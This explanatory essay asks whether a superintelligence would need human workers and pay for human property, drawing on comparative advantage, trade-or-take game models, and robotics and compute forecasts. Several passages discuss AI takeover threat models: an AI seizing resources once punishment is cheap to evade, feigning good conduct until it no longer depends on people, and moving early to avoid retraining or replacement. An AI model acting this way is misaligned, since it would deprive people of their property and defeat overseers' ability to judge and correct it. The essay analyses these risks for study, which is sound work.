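# Would a superintelligence need humans, and would it pay for their resources?

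## What does it mean to need humans, or to pay them?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at every kind of work, including planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one, but economists and AI researchers debate how people would fare alongside it because wages, taxes, strikes and votes all developed when employers and governments needed people.

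Whether a superintelligence would need humans and pay for their resources is three questions. Would it need human work? Would it pay for human property, or take it without the owner's consent or payment? And would people still make decisions that matter?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A landlord can live on rent without working, and in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi imagines all of humanity in that position. He argues for giving AIs property rights but does not assume that they would hire anyone. He says humans could be "pure rentiers", living off what they own, and AIs would not seize their property because doing so might damage capital markets in general. Assadi contrasts this with a similar proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who expect AIs to keep wanting human labour, for instance to maintain data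 centres.

An enslaved labourer is useful but unpaid. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) describes enslavement by an AI as an arrangement in which the owner has a right to a person's output and does not pay the market price for it. A person can also own wealth and receive income from it without controlling it, like a child with a large trust fund whose trustees make all the decisions.

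Economic agency is the power to earn, own and buy, and thereby to influence what an economy produces. Political agency is the power to influence collective decisions by voting, striking, paying or refusing tax, or holding office. Today each supports the other. Fisher points out in *Liberty by Design* that companies, governments and armies all stop functioning if enough people leave them. Employees refuse illegal tasks or report them, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under orders. A fully automated institution has no people who could leave or refuse. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that voters would remain a main source of power once they supplied neither economic nor military strength. On that view, people could lose their political agency without anyone seizing it, a process that writers on AI call gradual disempowerment.

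### What sets a wage

The forum essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives workable definitions of labour and capital, the two things that earn income. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI about as capable as humans at any task.) Labour is human mental and physical effort that produces something of value. Capital goods are things humans have built for use in production, such as factories, data centres and software. "Capital" covers both these goods and the money that can pay for them.

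In a competitive market, the price of an input, such as labor, depends on its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Suppose four bakers make 400 loaves a day and five make 460. The average is then 92 loaves per baker, but the fifth adds only 60, so a bakery that pays the fifth baker more than the value of 60 loaves loses money on the hire. In *We Won't be Missed*, a model of work after AGI, Restrepo (2025) applies this rule to both people and compute. Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems, measured in operations per second.

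Compute has other uses, so every task an AI performs has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the next best use of that compute. Suppose an hour of book-keeping would tie up compute that could otherwise earn $5 designing chips. Whoever runs the AI then gains by hiring a human book-keeper at any wage below $5, even if the AI keeps better books. Thompson similarly argues that an AI busy with nanomachines or interstellar engineering might prefer to leave mundane production to people. Whoever can do a task at the lower opportunity cost has a comparative advantage in it.

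"Need" has a strong and a weak sense, and arguments about superintelligence mix the two. An employer needs workers in the strong sense if production fails without them, and in the weak sense if hiring them is cheaper than the alternative. Restrepo expects people to be needed only in the weak sense after AGI. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". Wages in his model still stay above zero, because each worker saves some compute.

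A wage above zero may still be too low to live on. Nothing in the book-keeping example keeps pay above the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. If cheaper compute cut the cost of the hour's work from $5 to 50 cents, an eight-hour day would pay at most $4. The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the general point that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone earns for doing it.

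Wage levels also differ from the labour share, the part of national income that goes to wages. If national income grows from 100 to 10,000 while total wages grow from 60 to 90, workers as a group earn 50% more, but the labour share falls from 60% to 0.9%. In Restrepo's model, where compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages are no lower than before AGI and the labour share tends to zero. The economist Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, is more doubtful that the share would fall that far. He argues that a fall to basically nothing, unlike a fall from 60% to 30%, requires either that capital and labour be perfectly interchangeable or that capital outgrow labour without limit, and he finds the assumption behind unlimited growth extreme. By itself, a forecast of the labour share is a poor guide to whether workers can eat and a better guide to who will hold the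 economic weight.

### Property as an enforceable claim

People without wages might live on what they own, but only if their ownership is enforced. A property right, in this sense, is a claim that someone can and will enforce. A title deed protects a field only if courts and police are strong enough to keep others off it and someone thinks the field is worth the trouble.

Thompson models the idea as a small game. The AI is misaligned, which normally means that its goals differ from those its makers intended. Thompson uses a stricter definition, in which the AI gives human welfare no weight at all. The AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. It moves first and either buys the zinc or takes it. If it takes the zinc, the humans either let the matter go or enforce their ownership by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, for example with fines or by capping its electricity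 and compute. The AI gains S if it takes the zinc and goes unpunished, gains E if it trades, and loses P if the humans punish it. Thompson assumes that S > E > −P, so taking the zinc is the AI's best option if it goes unpunished and its worst if it is punished. The humans lose H if they let the matter go and C if they enforce.

The solution starts with the humans' choice and works backwards. If the zinc is worth 100 to them and enforcement costs 40, they will enforce, since they would rather lose 40 than 100. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If enforcement costs 150, they will let the zinc go, and the AI foresees this and takes it. (The numbers are illustrative; Thompson uses symbols.) The AI is completely indifferent to people in both cases, and only the cost of enforcement differs. Even a fairly strong humanity would therefore tolerate some taking, much as societies tolerate some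 crime because stamping it out would cost too much.

So an owner is safe from an AI of this kind only if somebody can punish it severely enough to make trading better for it than taking, and finds it worthwhile to do so. The enforcer need not be the owner, or even human. Assadi relies on AIs that want secure property for their own reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't think this would help people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine a city whose laws assign most of the property to mice and require the human residents to follow the mice's decisions. They predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power there, whatever the laws said. In a remark that Zvi quotes, Yudkowsky compares human legal title in the face of a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it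 at the sea.

The mice illustrate a claim that no one can enforce, but the story assumes the owners are helpless. Whether humans would be that helpless is disputed, and it depends on how strong the AI is and whom it answers to.

### Three situations

Almost every argument about work and property after superintelligence takes place in one of three situations, often without saying which.

Human-owned AI systems obey their owners, and the income they generate goes to people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) consider this scenario and expect full automation to produce ever-growing inequality between human investors and everybody else. Restrepo also assumes human ownership when he says that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", referring to land and other scarce resources.

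With law-abiding AIs, many systems act for themselves but earn, trade and own property under laws that also cover humans. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes such a "dual" economy. Its transformative AI performs every economically valuable task better than humans and controls its own earnings, perhaps because companies gave it that authority under competitive pressure, or perhaps because it seized it. The AI respects human ownership of physical capital, and both humans and AI continue to accumulate capital. But the AI's capital grows so much faster that the human share gradually approaches zero, even though no one takes humans' property. The paper adds that inequality among humans might even decline.

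"Law-abiding" describes conduct, whatever the motive. Thompson's paperclip maker counts as law-abiding as long as enforcement is cheap enough, even though it does not care about the people whose zinc it buys.

In the unstoppable AI scenario, an AI acts for itself and no person, government or rival can stop it. Growiec and colleagues describe how the dual economy could turn into this scenario. The two economies compete for energy, land and minerals on a finite planet, and a sufficiently capable AI may decide to disregard human property and seize all physical capital. Human incomes would then be whatever the AI allowed, possibly nothing.

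The models that predict wages assume that humans own the AI or that it obeys the law. Restrepo studies a competitive equilibrium, in which firms hire workers and rent compute at market prices and nobody takes anything by force. Growiec and colleagues state that all of their policy analysis assumes humanity has avoided an AI takeover. The argument that a superintelligence would take resources, by contrast, is about an AI that nobody can stop. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky observes that the labour of Native Americans "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". He is describing a party strong enough to choose between the labour and the land.

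Many disputes come from confusing these situations. The forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains how this happens. The classical theory of trade shows that two countries gain by specialising, compared with what each could produce alone. That comparison makes sense only if each country is free to refuse to trade. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he would still have wanted an efficient division of labour between the two, but whether the Portuguese gained from it would have depended on his preferences. Horses were in a similar position to the conquered Portuguese, because they could not refuse to work for humans.

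The discussion beneath the post shows this confusion. One reader objects that the superintelligence's opportunity cost is what matters, so trade makes sense whenever its own time is valuable enough. The author replies that somebody who can force you to hand over your production, with no loss in its value, has no reason to trade. Both are right, because the reader is explaining when human labour would be worth using, while the author is asking why the superintelligence would pay for it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, another forum post, addresses both questions. It argues that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people if they already have guarantees that protect them, but adds no security if they have none.

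Zvi makes a similar complaint about Trammell and Patel. He disputes premises that he finds implicit in their forecast, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that private property claims hold indefinitely, at any scale. He grants that if all the premises were true, extreme inequality among humans would follow by "basic math". This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers the forecast as a prediction of what will happen, but it doesn't affect the conditional claim about what follows if people do keep their property. Whether they would keep it depends on whether developers can make AIs do as they intend and on how strong the AIs are compared with everybody else, so a wage model can't settle the question.

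### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody has observed a superintelligence hire, buy or take anything, so most of the evidence comes from models. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, which can be useful. Thompson's game, for example, proves that indifference to human welfare does not by itself imply taking people's resources. But he assumes the order of the payoffs, and no one yet knows whether the losses from punishing a real superintelligence would exceed the harm it did. The models also describe different systems. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all human work with compute, and distinguishes it from a superintelligence that improves itself far beyond human levels, so his results need adjusting before they apply to superintelligence. A more efficient system would do the same work with less compute, which would lower the most anyone would pay a person to do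 it, unless compute became more valuable.

Writers partly fill the gap with analogies to history and animals. Thompson begins with Viking raiders and feudal lords, and his more hopeful cases draw on research about rulers who preserved their subjects' output in order to tax it. That comparison already assumes that the subjects produce something the ruler wants. Yudkowsky prefers the example of horses, which could end up at the glue factory once feeding them was no longer profitable. A reader commenting on the post about horses gives figures showing that the American population fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since recovered to about 6.65 million. Another reader guesses that horses survived because people enjoy riding them. We can't infer from this history whether a superintelligence would enjoy having people around.

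The only direct evidence comes from observations of present systems. Thompson cites four studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AIs far weaker than a superintelligence pursued, or showed interest in, subgoals such as acquiring resources and power. These findings make it more plausible that a superintelligence would do the same, but they don't show whether anyone could stop it or what it would pay for an hour of human work.

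## Would a superintelligence depend on people at first, and for how long?

An AI system can run only while it has electricity, cooling and working chips. People do most of the work of supplying these today, and without them the machines would stop. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that if an AI killed everyone today, it would also destroy itself. A superintelligence would start out on much the same infrastructure, however clever it was.

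| What a data centre needs | Who provides it today | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power-station operators, line workers, electricians | Servers shut down once backup power runs out |
| Cooling | Chiller and controls technicians, plumbers | Chips overheat and switch off |
| Repairs and spare parts | Data-centre technicians, parts makers | Broken machines stay broken and capacity shrinks |
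| New chips | Engineers and technicians at chip plants, many in Taiwan | Nothing replaces worn-out chips |
| Raw materials | Miners, refinery workers, mechanics on site | Factories run out of supplies |
| Transport | Drivers, ship crews, loaders | Parts and fuel don't arrive |

Some of these failures would come within hours and others only after years. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. An AI without a chip plant could keep going for longer than that by running its chips gently and salvaging more from offices and homes, but it would need a broken power line repaired much sooner.

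Few of the people a superintelligence would depend on work in data centres; the rest work on power grids and in factories, mines and ports. An AI data centre typically employs between 15 and 300 people, according to an analysis reported in Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs*. Even Meta's enormous Hyperion site in Louisiana should provide only 1,000 permanent jobs, after 7,500 during construction. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress at the evaluation organisation METR, guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She made that guess in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Timothy B. Lee, and would like someone to replace it with a proper count.

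Chip plants may be the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of technicians know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a generally capable AI could also relearn it by reading and experimenting. A superintelligence would presumably need fewer experiments, but each one would still require a working machine and a person or robot to operate it.

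### Robots, chips and power in late 2026

Factories now make humanoid robots in the tens of thousands, but most of these machines do no productive work. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. Yu's (2026) *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* gives a slightly lower count. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* cites an estimate that more than 60% of shipments in those six months went to entertainment, data collection or research.

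In one of the better documented factory deployments, 15 humanoid robots load and unload parts at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate above 98%, but only after about 15,000 practice grasps. Each loading cycle takes the robots 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The same article predicts that humanoids won't be able to do the welding, painting and wiring in car factories for at least eight years. The best robot hands now match human hands in dexterity but not in touch. Durability is also a problem, and the American robot maker Reflex wants the wires in its machines to survive 20 million bends.

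Robots have also started to do work inside data centres. Meta has been testing two-armed robots for cable work under human supervision, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, and one employee fears that robots could replace 80% of the technicians. But Meta's inspection robot has a greyscale camera that cannot tell green warning lights from red ones, so people still have to check some faults, according to Assodigitale's *Meta testa robot per automatizzare le attività nei suoi data center* (2026).

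Demand for human workers is rising. TechRadar's *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* describes a survey in which 53% of data-centre operators had trouble filling vacancies, up from 46% a year earlier. *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) reports a similar shortage across the American building trades. Chips and electricity are also scarce. Cotra says AI companies are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of their chips. One planned data centre in Queensland will need new generating capacity equal to a quarter of the state's power.

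### People as hands

An AI that can pay people can act on the physical world without robots or force. To get a new transformer for a data centre, for example, it could order the part from a manufacturer, book a haulier, hire an electrician through an agency and pay an inspector to send photographs. Each would be doing an ordinary job at an ordinary price, without having to know who the client is or what the building is for, and none would decide whether the project should go ahead. If banks refused to deal with an AI, it would have to persuade only one person or company to sign on its behalf.

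Depending on people for labor is very different from having a human in the loop, where a system's decision takes effect only after a person approves it or declines to stop it. An electrician who turns down a job doesn't block the AI's decision, because the AI can hire another electrician.

Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Milder forms already exist, with human companies in charge. A San Francisco startup called Asimov pays people to go about their working day covered in sensors, and some delivery firms employ workers in low-wage countries to supervise small fleets of semi-autonomous vehicles.

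Cotra suggests that thousands of people, alongside millions of robots, might be enough to support a superintelligence. Lee first says tens of millions and later admits he doesn't know the number, but he is sure that thousands are too few because the work is so scattered. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile, and someone else has to climb the telephone pole or crawl under the floor to connect a cable. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would need something like a functioning society, whereas one that needed a thousand could manage with a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

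### The point of self-sufficiency

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, power plants and factories, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It must be able to repair and reproduce its whole supply chain, down to mining the quartz for new chips. Ability alone is not enough, so an AI that could run power stations is not self-sufficient while people still run them.

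Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Neither derives these figures from a model. They disagree mainly about robot bodies. Cotra believes that poor control software limits humanoid robots more than poor hardware does, so better AI would make existing bodies useful. Lee expects repair costs and reliability problems to take much longer to fix. Six years ago he wrote about a sidewalk delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to become widespread, but it still hasn't. He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with cheap specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, which would leave people essential for a long time.

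Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks the narrower question of how fast an automated economy could grow once AI can do all human work. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry holds. From these he calculates the fastest the whole economy could grow if robots replaced workers and all output went into more machinery.

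Suppose, for example, that an industry has plant worth 60 and makes output worth 100 a year, of which 50 goes on materials, energy and replacing worn-out equipment. The other 50 can become new plant. If all of it is reinvested continuously, the industry grows at a rate of 50/60, or 83% a year, and doubles in about ten months. If half of that 50 goes to consumers instead, doubling takes 20 months.

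Assuming no new technology, Binder himself finds that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. Raising the cost of robots and chips tenfold hardly changes this rate, because they make up a small part of total output. A few tasks that still needed people wouldn't stop the growth either. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

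The start would be slower, since today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. The incentive to build them would be strong. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock at a job that pays people $30 an hour would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

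These figures depend on the assumption that AI could operate machines for every kind of work, and Lee doubts that it will be able to within the next two decades. Binder also counts time from the arrival of AGI, and he does not claim to know when that will be.

Suppose that 50,000 humanoids are in working order at the end of 2026, about twice the number shipped in the first half of the year. Lee talks about needing 100 million to a billion robots to replace people. The stock would pass 100 million after about eleven doublings, which takes until late 2037 at one doubling a year and until 2048 at one every two years. Reaching a billion would take a little more than three further doublings. If half of the robots wear out each year, factories must build 75,000 in the first year, rather than 50,000, to double the stock. But much of the work would go to robotic arms and self-driving excavators,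 which this count leaves out.

### Does intelligence run out of things to do?

A superintelligence might shorten all these delays by thinking harder, but only up to a point, as the neuroscientist Kording and the labour economist Marinescu argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They divide production into intelligence and physical means, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator, which they call effectors. Intelligence reduces the waste in how people or machines use an effector, and once that waste is gone, more intelligence adds nothing. In their essay *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they give the example of a baseball batter, who would still miss balls that are out of reach even with an infinitely clever brain.

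In their model, output Y depends on physical input P and intelligence input I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

τ sets the weight of the physical side, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, meaning production needs both. With τ = ½ and ρ = −1, chosen for easy arithmetic, the formula becomes Y = 2PI/(P + I). If P and I both equal 1, output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.82 and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, but no amount raises it to 2. Doubling P raises that limit to 4.

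The evidence for saturation comes from people and from much weaker machines. Kording and Marinescu note that information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak, even though computing costs fell enormously. In a 2024 American survey, generative AI saved 1.4% of working time across the whole workforce. Noah Smith observes on the blog Noahpinion that very capable AI exists in 2026, yet people still commute, sit at computers and collect their pay much as before. This evidence is equally consistent with slow adoption, and it comes from economies in which people were still building the factories.

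A reader commenting on the essay makes the obvious reply that intelligence can design robots, and factories to make them, and so provide its own means of physical action. In terms of the formula, P would no longer be fixed. Kording and Marinescu concede in their paper that progress in robotics could make human physical labour much easier to replace. They doubt this will happen quickly, because the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000, and the decline has been slowing. Prices for humanoid robots may be falling faster. The average price of those made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times, though this is one company over two years and a shift towards smaller models may explain part of the drop.

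Saturation in the returns to intelligence is compatible with Binder's explosion, because Kording and Marinescu describe the value of extra intelligence with a fixed stock of machines, while Binder calculates how fast that stock could grow with intelligence no better than ours. Together they suggest that a new superintelligence would soon exhaust the gains from better planning and turn to expanding its physical capacity. It would still have to wait for construction, since large American manufacturing projects take 25.6 months on average, and greater intelligence could shorten that time but hardly eliminate it. Cotra sees one possible way to avoid the wait, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find something like this but thinks it could take decades.

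### A period to bargain, or a postponement?

People can make demands of machines for as long as the machines depend on them. In Thompson's game about the zinc, an AI that cares nothing for its trading partners still buys from them if they can punish it with little loss to themselves. They can do so when the AI would stop working without its electricians. On this hopeful reading of physical dependence, humanity has somewhere between a few years and several decades to set terms.

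The less hopeful reading is that a capable AI would foresee the end of its dependence on people and behave well until then. If people can easily enforce their claim to the zinc now, but doing so will take more resources than the zinc is worth once robots run the grid, the AI's best plan is to buy today and take later. A decade is a short wait for an AI that expects to last for centuries, although how much its patience protects people depends on details of the trade-or-take models. People could therefore infer little from the AI's good conduct about how it would act afterwards, since an AI that respected their property and one that was waiting to take it would behave alike during this period.

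Waiting until it was self-sufficient would also carry risks for an AI. Developers might retrain or replace it first, or a rival might overtake it, so it could have reason to move early. Cotra points out that an AI attempting a takeover while it still needed people would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for those steps. But she also thinks it plausible that AIs could take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for essential physical tasks. Such AIs would have a reason not to kill their workers, even while ruling them.

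People would also have to act together to use their bargaining power, and most of the incentives discourage that. Binder expects that the rush to build robots could draw more workers into factories for a time, so the best wages may come from building their own replacements. Workers who wear sensors for a robotics company are selling the unwritten knowledge that makes them hard to replace. Governments also have an incentive to allow the robots. Binder argues that if one state kept them out, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and that a country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years.

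A superintelligence's early dependence on people seems real, but useful only for securing things that will last after the dependence ends. A promise from the AI would not last unless somebody could still enforce it later. Reliable ways of checking what an AI wants might last, and so might a decision to keep some essential work, such as maintaining the power grid, in human hands after machines could do it. Such a decision would extend the time people have to bargain, because an AI's self-sufficiency depends on what people hand over as well as on what it can do. It would also reduce output somewhat, and it would work only as long as every country able to build its own robots went along with it.

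## Does comparative advantage guarantee people paid work?

Once robots can run the power stations and chip plants, nobody will need people in the strong sense, but someone might still hire them to save compute. The usual reason for expecting this is a theorem by David Ricardo, an early nineteenth-century English economist, who showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. A superintelligence would have an absolute advantage in all work, meaning it could do any job with fewer inputs than a person. But Ricardo's result depends on opportunity costs rather than absolute advantage, so being worse at everything doesn't by itself leave people without a job.

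### Ricardo's theorem in hot dogs

Yudkowsky explains the theorem of comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, but he denies that it protects people from a superintelligence. In his example, two invented countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
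| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at both. Without trade, it spends 18 hours on three batches of hot dogs and 8 hours on two batches of buns. Sylvania spends 30 hours on hot dogs and 20 on buns.

Freedonia then offers 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Baking the extra buns takes Freedonia 8 hours, but making those 15 hot dogs itself would have taken 9, so it saves an hour. It now works 25 hours in total, 16 baking 60 buns and 9 making 15 hot dogs. Sylvania spends 15 hours making the hot dogs it trades but no longer spends 20 baking buns, so it saves five hours. It now works 45 hours in total, making 45 hot dogs.

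Sylvania gains because it is less far behind at hot dogs than at buns. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Those are their opportunity costs, and any price between them, such as Yudkowsky's two buns per hot dog, leaves both countries better off.

More generally, suppose Freedonia needs h hours for a hot dog and b hours for a bun, while Sylvania needs H and B. Freedonia gains by buying a hot dog for p buns if baking those buns takes less time than making the hot dog, or pb < h. Sylvania gains by selling if baking the buns itself would take longer than making the hot dog, or pB > H. Both conditions hold when

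H/B < p < h/b

Only the ratios matter, so if Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both jobs, h and b would shrink by the same factor and the range of prices would still be 1.5 to 2.25. *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson 2026) makes the same point with two gardeners. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas, so Betty gives up two carrots for each banana she grows, and Adam gives up four. If a new technology makes Adam ten times as productive at both, he still gives up four carrots per banana, so Betty should still grow the bananas.

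### A limit that applies only to AI

Noah Smith applies the theorem to AI in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay from 2024 that he reposted in March 2026. He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task. He still thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that most people will have well-paid jobs, many of them much like today's. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, he argues, even someone who is merely a little less bad at drawing portraits than at anything else. (Strictly, this fails if two parties' ratios are identical for every job, but that would be quite a coincidence.)

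Smith uses an example that he traces to economics textbooks. A venture capitalist called Marc types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because an hour of typing is an hour away from making deals. Suppose he earns $1,000 an hour from deals and could type the day's letters in one hour. A secretary who needs four hours and charges $30 an hour does the job for $120, which leaves Marc $880 better off.

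But Marc hires help because there is only one of him. If he could run a copy of himself for $10 an hour, the copy would type the letters for $10, and he would pay the secretary at most $2.50 an hour. Anyone with enough chips can copy an AI, so Smith's argument requires a limit on the number of copies that doesn't also hold back people, which he calls a "producer-specific" constraint. If chips were scarce enough, every AI would have something more valuable to do than typing letters.

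In his introduction to the repost of his 2024 essay, Smith says he claimed only that plentiful, well-paid jobs were possible, though many readers took the essay as a promise that jobs would survive. He says one reason such jobs might last is that AI could face limits that don't apply to people. His two examples are a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use, both of which he says amount to a limit on data centres. He sees a greater economic danger in the possibility that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy" than in the possibility that it will take all the jobs. He therefore favours some legal limit, though perhaps not the hard cap that the American senator Bernie Sanders wants.

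Land and energy differ from chips because people need them to live. Suppose a field can either feed one worker or hold solar panels for servers that earn $500 a day. Its owner will grow food there only if the food brings in at least $500 a day. A worker whose labour saves $50 worth of compute a day has a comparative advantage and a job, but can't afford the food. A shortage of chips, land or energy raises what people can earn, but a shortage of land or energy also raises their cost of living.

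Smith expects governments to prevent this by limiting AI's use of energy or taxing its owners, since societies don't usually let most of their members starve. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to his original essay, objects that this replaces an economic proof that people will find work with a prediction about politics. The objection seems right. If a law reserves land and energy for people, the law protects them, and comparative advantage only helps determine which jobs they do. Smith's prediction also depends on governments still being able to overrule the owners of AI, or the AI itself.

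### Letting wages fall

Hendrickson relies on prices rather than on a fixed limit. Let w be the hourly wage and c the price of an hour of compute. For any task j, a worker completes L(j) units in an hour and the AI completes A(j) units with an hour of compute. Employers choose the worker when

w/L(j) < c/A(j)

A person can get a job if they cost less per unit of work than a machine. If an hour of compute costs $2 and processes 100 invoices, the AI processes each invoice for two cents. A person who processes five an hour gets the job only at a wage below 10 cents an hour. If the same person can tidy a storeroom half as fast as a robot that costs $2 an hour to run, they can get that job at any wage below $1 an hour. People therefore end up in the tasks where they are least far behind, and as long as the machines cost something to run, some wage is low enough to get people hired.

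Hendrickson argues that an AI improving at every task would eventually take all of them only if wages and the price of compute stayed the same. More capable AI increases demand for compute and reduces demand for labour, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are again the cheaper choice for some tasks. Running more AI agents doesn't avoid this effect, because the agents need compute too. He also expects a richer economy to create new tasks, partly because cheap labour gives people a reason to look for uses for it.

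History gives this last point some support. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, and that new occupations have appeared faster than machines have replaced old ones. But people were always better than those machines at some kinds of work, and they would not be better than a superintelligence at any.

Hendrickson says flatly that we should not fear a world in which machines do everything. The price mechanism he describes supports a weaker conclusion, that people would find work at some wage. He concedes that comparative advantage would be little comfort if everyone were living at subsistence. He then considers whether firms would invest in new work for people or in more automation, a question that goes well beyond Ricardo's argument.

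### How scarce is compute?

We can partly check Smith's condition. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, which summarises that research group's reports, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. Because agents don't sleep, they could run all week and put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million people working 40 hours each. If they also worked ten times as fast as people, they would match 1.4 to 7.2 billion people, compared with a world workforce of roughly 3.6 billion.

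The same chips could run billions of agents on smaller, efficient open models that anyone can download. Most existing jobs don't need the most capable AI. A secretary's wage would depend more on the cost of running the cheapest system that could do the job than on how busy the superintelligence was.

A reader commenting on the reply to Smith defends him by arguing that AIs would become "astronomically expensive exactly because they're so smart". In this reader's view, every AI would be working on fusion or disease, so diverting one would cost a fortune. This is a good point, and it applies to small models too, because a chip that runs a small model could run a large one instead. But the chip might do so much simple work in an hour that a person could earn very little doing the same work. Suppose an hour on a chip is worth $1,000 in research and a small model could process 100,000 invoices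 in that time. Each invoice then costs one cent, so a person who processes five an hour can earn at most five cents. For that person to earn $10 an hour, an hour on the chip would have to be worth $200,000.

Current AI agents are poor substitutes for employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models, including the top two on Epoch's capabilities index, attempted real tasks from the organisation's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. The count of possible agents therefore measures the supply of hardware, and nobody knows how much of that hardware one superintelligent worker would use.

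Epoch estimates that the total capacity to run agents on all AI chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold in a year. If the number of agents that could run on top models kept growing at that rate after 2027, it would overtake the number of human workers in two to three years. If it only doubled each year, it would take four to seven years.

Growth in AI computing capacity will probably slow somewhat. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the estimate, reports that the move from Nvidia's H200 chip to its GB300 multiplied capacity per chip by eight, but the next step should bring only a 2.2-fold gain. Money may also run short. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that building much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached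 prompts explode* reports that the manufacturer Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

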